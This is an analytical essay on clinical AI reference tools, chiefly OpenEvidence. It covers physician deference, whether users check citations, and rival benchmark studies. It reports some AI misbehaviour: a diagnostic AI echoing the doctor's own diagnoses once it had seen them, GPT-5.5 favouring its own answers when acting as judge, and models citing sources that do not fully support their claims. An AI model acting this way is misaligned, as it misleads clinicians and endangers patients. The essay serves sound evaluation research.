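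Doctors seem to defer to AI most on the cases they know least about. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write plans for patients and then revise them after seeing AI recommendations. The physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases. Deferring was mostly wise, since they also gained most from the AI in the specialist cases, where their agreement with recommended practice doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%.

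The title of an interview study by Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, describes a common-sense defence against bad advice. It works for a disease the doctor treats every week, but much less well for questions outside the doctor's specialty. Harvard Medical School reports that doctors often ask OpenEvidence such questions.

A doctor's opinion can also influence the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, compared doctors who consulted the AI first with doctors who gave their own opinion first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it worked independently, but 48% of the time when it had seen them. At least 96% of the doctors in each group said the AI's recommendations raised their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that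 confidence was probably unwarranted, since a system that has just read a doctor's opinion cannot confirm it independently. For treatment questions, a doctor could reduce this problem by asking "What should I give?" before "Should I give trimethoprim?"

### How often people look at the citations

No published study seems to report how often clinicians open the references in tools such as OpenEvidence, although the companies could presumably find out from their logs. The best available figures are for the general public.

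Researchers have suspected for some time that references reassure people who never read them. Zhang and colleagues, citing Venkit and colleagues (2024), write that readers often treat a citation as proof, so its presence alone can make a claim look confirmed.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust among 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For part of the group, the citations were web pages found by searching for the answer. For the rest, they came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

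Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones, although relevant ones raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. A company could therefore raise its users' trust by adding one irrelevant citation to an answer.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Even that overstates how much they checked, because moving the mouse over a citation number to reveal a web address counted as a check. Still, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once.

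Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that sceptical people check more, but finding an irrelevant link could also have lowered their trust. Participants who checked a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation, so a quick check may have removed the undeserved trust that a random citation added.

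Doctors may behave differently from the experiment's participants. They know how to read a paper, and a mistake about a patient matters more than a mistake about the distance to the moon, the experiment's sample question. But doctors have less time to check sources between appointments than the participants had.

### Six minutes of checking in a three-minute search

Even a conscientious doctor does not have time to check everything. If an answer has eight citations and each takes 45 seconds to open, search and read, checking them all takes six minutes. Kell and colleagues reported that clinicians usually spend less than three minutes on the whole search. If typing the question and reading the answer takes one minute, that leaves at most two minutes, enough to check two citations.

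The 45 seconds is an assumption, and probably too low for a long guideline. At about 40 questions a month, the typical rate on OpenEvidence in mid-2026, full checking would take each doctor four hours a month. Most doctors will reasonably decline to do that, so a system that relies on readers to catch its mistakes needs to make checking much quicker.

The simplest change is to show the quote beside the claim. If reading a quote takes ten seconds, a doctor can read all eight in 80 seconds without opening a document. Zhang and colleagues tested models on this design but did not test whether it helps clinicians catch mistakes. The CORA experiment suggests that many readers would accept a relevant quote that doesn't fully support the claim, and models often supply such quotes. The display should therefore state which part of the claim is unsupported, for example, "The quote gives the dose but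 not the starting date."

A system can also highlight the riskiest claims so that doctors check those first. Suppose one of the eight citations is faulty and the doctor has time to check two. Checking two at random gives a 25% chance of finding it. If the system highlights two claims and includes the faulty one 60% of the time, checking those two raises the chance to 60%. Doses, thresholds and drugs to avoid are obvious candidates, along with any claim whose quote is incomplete. But doctors will probably treat everything else as safe, so highlighting the wrong claims could be worse than highlighting none.

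The third change is to have software check each answer against its sources once, before the answer appears, so that hundreds of thousands of doctors don't have to repeat the comparison. Checking the answers to roughly 28 million questions a month, at six minutes each, would take clinicians 2.8 million hours.

A label such as "verified" would be another reassuring sign that could appear on a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps on medical images made radiologists quicker to accept an AI system's diagnoses, whether right or wrong. It may be safer to warn about claims that fail verification than to mark those that pass. Chanda and colleagues also propose warning the doctor when the search found little, and requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. Requiring that check for every question would take too much time, but it could be reasonable when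 the answer would change a chemotherapy dose.

The fact that doctors like one of these features does not show that it works. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match their topic, or with no passages. Researchers could then see which displays help doctors reject the wrong answers. Such a test would be unusual. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

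### Textbooks, colleagues and a record of accuracy

A sceptic could reply that this holds AI to a higher standard than any other source. Doctors seldom look up the references in a textbook, and they don't ask a cardiologist for citations over the phone. They rely on these sources because they have proved reliable in the past, and the physicians in Cook and colleagues' focus groups seemed to treat reference tools the same way. On this view, a developer should spend its money on proving that the system is accurate, because few people will ever open the links. Many doctors would probably sympathise. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians called validation of safety and efficacy important for adopting AI, though that does not mean they consider it more important than citations.

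The CORA experiment allows a rough test of this argument. Doctors started with 521 right answers. In 171 decisions CORA was right and the doctor wrong, and in 48 it was the other way round. These counts show how the same doctors would have scored under other policies:

| Policy | Right answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Ignore CORA | 521 (70.8%) |
| What the doctors did | 608 (82.6%) |
| Follow CORA only if a passage seems to support it | 619 (84.1%) |
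| Always follow CORA | 644 (87.5%) |
| Follow CORA only when it is right | 692 (94.0%) |

The doctors had examined every passage, but they would still have been right more often if they had always followed CORA instead of their own judgement. This strongly supports the sceptic. CORA was right 87.5% of the time on such questions and dermatologists alone were right 70.8% of the time, so a doctor who knew both figures would have had good reason to follow CORA without reading the passages.

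The last row shows that doctors who could tell when CORA was wrong would have made 44 mistakes, instead of 92 with blind trust. The passages did not enable doctors to tell, but better ones might.

The result also depends on knowing that the system's track record applies to the case at hand. CORA's 87.5% comes from exam-style questions for which its automatic check found that the search had returned enough evidence, and fewer than half of the questions in the full collection passed that check. A doctor with an unusual patient needs to know how often the system is right about similar patients. Because the check is automatic, a product could at least show the doctor when the track record does not apply.

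Trusting a textbook or a colleague without checking is also safer than trusting an AI system that way. Thousands of readers see the same textbook paragraph, so somebody is likely to notice an error and report it to the editors. A colleague can say "I'm not sure, ask a kidney specialist", and will hear about it if the advice goes wrong. An AI system writes a new answer for each question, perhaps only one person reads it, and its developer may have changed the model since the last evaluation.

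Rare mistakes are also hard to rule out by testing. If evaluators check 300 answers and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number checked). At 28 million questions a month, a 1% rate would mean 280,000 dangerous answers each month.

Doctors need not open every link, and a good record on the same kind of question is a better reason for trust than a list of references. But someone has to establish that record, and precise citations make the work much faster. A hospital could have a pharmacist check every citation in 300 answers that its doctors received. At six minutes per answer, the audit would take 30 hours. It would take far longer if the system cited only whole guidelines.

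## What comparisons of systems in use have shown

In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. A hospital could have used either result to justify its choice of system. Neither group checked whether the sources cited in the answers supported what the answers said.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, based largely at NYU Langone Health in New York, released an early version of their study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in December 2025. They then tested newer general models and added questions from practising doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 12 June 2026. All three general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI system from the publisher of UpToDate.

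Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general models on all five qualities they rated.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real queries | 100 that doctors had put to NYU's internal version of GPT | 620 that doctors had put to OpenEvidence |
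| Other questions | 500 from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Raters of the real queries | 12 US physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 US physicians, each rating questions from their own specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
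| Result on the real queries | Gemini 3.62, GPT 3.54, Claude 3.52, OpenEvidence 3.24, UpToDate 3.17 | OpenEvidence ahead by 24.7 points on accuracy and 38.8 on source quality |

### MedQA and HealthBench

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the published study, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

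That comparison was uneven because the researchers collected the clinical tools' answers between September and November 2025 but tested the general models in February 2026, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). In the earlier version, with models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.4%, which was not significantly better than either clinical tool.

HealthBench, which OpenAI developed, contains 5,000 health conversations between a model and a patient or professional. A language model grades each reply against a list of points based on physicians' opinions. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

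A reviewer of the first draft objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that its GPT-4.1 had graded the answers, and that its GPT-5 was among the top performers. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but these were also the three general models being tested, so each helped to grade its own answers. OpenEvidence's score fell from 74.3% to 62.6%, apparently for the same answers, though the scoring may have changed in other ways too. The researchers agreed to treat HealthBench as supplementary and the 100 real queries as their main evidence.

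### The 100 real queries

Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. OpenEvidence did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results, which scored 3.27.

OpenEvidence's lowest mark was 2.84 for clarity, and the researchers suggested that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". If the overall score is a plain average of the four marks, the other three averaged 3.37. Physicians could add notes to low marks, but these were optional, so counts of the problems they mentioned are rough. For OpenEvidence, physicians mentioned disorganised writing 13 times and factual errors four times (three each for GPT and Claude). But they mentioned missing safety information 12 times (four each for GPT and Claude), which is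 a more serious problem than disorganised writing.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's actual answers averaged:

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 ≈ 3.7

That would put them level with Gemini's. An average score cannot show whether a system wrote poor answers or declined to answer, or whether it was right to decline.

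The physicians also disagreed about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which is read like kappa) between 0.10 and 0.20. The ratings can support a comparison of averages, but they are a poor guide to which answers were bad.

### What a lead of 24.7 points means

Feng and colleagues showed physicians two answers in the same layout and asked which was better on each quality, allowing ties. They then calculated:

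win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The 24.7-point win difference on accuracy compares how often physicians judged each system more accurate, not how many accurate answers each gave. When comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and the two about equal the rest of the time. Two answers can be about equal because both are wrong. When the researchers counted only verdicts of "much better", OpenEvidence's lead over all three models fell to 9.6 points.

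Answer length affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 came last on every quality, and its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, it won about as many accuracy comparisons as it lost. But OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length cannot explain its lead.

### Why the results differ

Each group took its real queries from users of one competitor, and doctors may send different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher, told Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

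Eric Oermann, senior author on the NYU study, offers another explanation in Palmer (2026), *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* He says NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, whereas the OpenEvidence queries were far longer. This is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 queries that Feng and colleagues published, nearly all of which are single sentences, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?"

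The origin of the queries cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the groups also got different results on HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points on HealthBench in the NYU study, but physicians in the other study preferred it to the general models by 14.1 points on accuracy. The NYU group had language models check answers against a list of points, while the other group had specialists choose between answers. The NYU group had also collected OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers about nine months earlier, and the product may have improved a good deal since.

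Layout may have mattered too. The NYU group entered every question into the clinical tools by hand through a browser. When a reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, the group declined because it considered layout part of what a doctor uses. Feng and colleagues instead obtained OpenEvidence's answers through an API, a direct software connection, to avoid formatting errors from copying a web page. A uniform layout would help a system whose main weakness was clarity.

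### The disputes over interests

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU group of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. The company said the researchers had asked for API access to build a competing product and published the paper after being refused. Oermann replied that the group stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required.

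If true, the allegation suggests a motive for bias, but it does not identify an error. The 2025 version did disclose that Oermann consults for Google, whose Gemini model ranked first on MedQA and the real queries.

The company's complaint about the questions is more persuasive. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have learned the answers in training. This problem, called contamination, is the first point in the company's critique as Kucharski quotes it in *Benchmark bickering*. Contamination cannot explain the result on the 100 real queries, which were private. But UpToDate complained that nobody else could reproduce the test without access to those queries.

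According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached the researchers behind the opposing study three days after the NYU paper appeared. The company supplied the queries, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the data without knowing which system was which. These safeguards are useful but cannot correct for an unusual group of respondents.

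The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points, and those without accounts favoured it by 22.6 points. Familiarity may therefore have increased its lead but probably does not explain all of it. Physicians who dislike the company may also have been less likely to answer its email, whether or not they had an account.

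### A comparison with cases from neither company

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, along with 1,000 variants. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A system made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three raters considered severely harmful, or left out one they considered severely harmful to omit.

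The version from July 2026 tested clinical tools from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. These tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models, according to Palmer. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor cannot find by checking an answer's citations.

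Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity's tool ranked first, but the differences among the four clinical tools were small enough that they could be due to chance. Where Wu and colleagues had results for both methods, clinical tools did worse when researchers entered cases by hand than when they used an API. The dates and number of cases differed, so this only weakly suggests that the NYU group's method put the clinical tools at a disadvantage.

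This is the best evidence so far that clinical tools can outperform general models, because the cases did not come from users of either kind of system. But the cases concern individual patients, so the result may not apply to general questions about the literature.

### Rating sources that were hidden

In the main analysis by Feng and colleagues, 100 physicians rated answers shown without their citations. They still had to decide which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify, but they could judge only by the wording, including any guidelines or trials named in the text. OpenEvidence's 38.8-point lead on source quality comes from these ratings.

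The other 49 physicians saw the citations, and OpenEvidence's lead grew on every quality:

| Quality | Citations hidden | Citations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |

Seeing the citations should affect ratings of source quality and verifiability. OpenEvidence's lead on completeness grew by 21 points, which is odd because the text of the answers was the same. The researchers assigned physicians to the two groups at random, so the citations may have made OpenEvidence's answers look more thorough, or revealed which answers were OpenEvidence's. In either case, the physicians were probably not judging each quality separately.

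The physicians agreed least on verifiability, with a kappa of 9%, compared with 23% to 38% on the other qualities. Random disagreement usually shrinks a lead, so the overall preference for OpenEvidence is probably real. But it isn't clear what the physicians understood by "easier to verify", and nobody asked them to verify anything. They took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and give five ratings, which left little time to open a source.

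A preference for an answer is therefore weak evidence that its sources support it. The NYU group acknowledged that it had not assessed citation quality, and Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations either. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so another group could now compare the answers with the cited sources with fairly little effort.

### Language models as judges

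Feng and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same pairs of answers, without citations. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but often ranked the other systems differently. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs across the five qualities. If there were no ties, the averages imply these counts:

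| Judge | Average τ | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Tossing a coin for each pair would give about 15. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, and combining the three models did not remove this bias. The judges also reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did.

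Some of the disagreement is less serious than it looks. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so their order could easily be due to chance. The judges also had no examples or detailed marking scheme, and their reasoning was set to the minimum.

LLM judges do much better on narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues used one to check which actions from an expert list appeared in a plan. Its agreement with physicians (kappa 0.80) was slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with each other (0.78). A developer could use such a judge to check whether an answer mentions a kidney threshold, but should not rely on it to decide which of two answers is better for patients.

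### A perfect MedQA score

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 8 September 2026 that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Six weeks earlier, the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, had told Palmer that researchers who wanted API access should not use multiple-choice benchmarks.

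The score shows that Darwin can answer exam questions extremely well. It doesn't measure provenance, because a system gets the mark for choosing the right option even if it attaches an invented reference. Because each question has one accepted answer, the exam doesn't test whether a system can explain a disagreement between guidelines or recognise that nobody has studied a treatment, and a system that always sounds certain can still score 100%.

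Most users may not get their answers from Darwin either. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* describes Darwin as a research preview, and TechTarget reports that the new default is Osler, a faster model that answers in under five seconds. A hospital needs test results for the model its doctors will use.

### A test of the six criteria

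TechTarget also quotes a statement that clinical tools should ultimately be judged by the standard that Feng and colleagues set. Real queries and specialist raters are a clear improvement on an exam, but a test of the six criteria would also need questions designed to expose particular failures:

| Criterion | Questions to ask | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | Ones on which a flawed review contradicts a better trial | How often the answer follows the better evidence |
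| Guidance | "Should I ...?" questions that a current guideline covers | Whether the answer gives the action, its strength and the certainty of the evidence |
| Setting | The same question from Nottingham, Glasgow and Nairobi | Whether the advice fits local guidance and supplies |
| Rationale | Ordinary clinical questions | The share of claims that the cited passages fully support |
| Conflict | Ones on which studies disagree for a known reason, such as vitamin D and falls | Whether the answer reports the disagreement and explains it |
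| Uncertainty | Ones that recent systematic reviews could not answer, mixed with ones they could | Wrong answers given and right answers withheld |

Independent researchers should choose the questions and recruit the raters. They should test every product in the same week, in the form that doctors use, and record its version. Some questions should come from doctors who use none of the products, and the researchers should keep a new set of questions private for the next round.

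Testing four systems with 100 questions for each criterion would produce 2,400 answers. If two reviewers each spent six minutes on every answer, they would need 480 hours in total. By comparison, the 1,156 comparisons of real queries by Feng and colleagues took about 41 hours, based on the median time per comparison. The larger test is affordable for companies of this size, and an LLM judge could do some of the narrower checks. A percentage based on 100 questions would have a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so it would be precise enough to reveal large failures but not to rank similar products.

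Doximity may already have some of the necessary data. In its PeerCheck system, physicians review answers for accuracy and strength of evidence. Fortune reports that every answer goes through PeerCheck, while Palmer describes reviews of only a subset. Publishing the review results, including the failures, would be more useful than another exam score.

### Effects on decisions and patients

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of how AI affects doctors' decisions. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans were better on average when physicians had access to AI. But physicians often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and those who used AI still scored below leading models used alone.

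The scoring may exaggerate that shortfall, because plans score higher when they spell out every step, and a doctor may leave out routine advice they would give anyway. The study measured written plans, so it cannot show what happened to any patient. It also did not test whether citations helped the physicians decide which suggestions to accept.

There is still very little evidence on how these systems affect patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence" that any of them improve patient outcomes. Rodman doubts that anyone expects reference material to improve outcomes, but that may be expecting too little. Maggio and colleagues' review of older reference tools found a small average benefit to patients, though mostly from weak studies.

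Oermann suggests following the patients of doctors with and without access to AI. Nadler proposes comparing readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths across health systems that adopted different tools by chance. Ethan Goh, one of the researchers behind NOHARM, warned Palmer that such comparisons would have many confounding factors. For example, a hospital that adopts a new tool early may also have more staff or healthier patients.

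Randomising clinics to get a tool now or a year later would deal with much of that problem, but the trial would have to be large. Suppose that 2% of patients suffer a serious drug error and the tool prevents one in ten of these errors, reducing the rate to 1.8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.018 × 0.982) / 0.002² ≈ 73,000 patients

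Randomising whole clinics would require even more participants, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. A company with hundreds of thousands of users could probably recruit enough doctors, but the researchers would also need patients' records. The model might change before the trial ended, so they would have to record each version and test whether its answers had changed.
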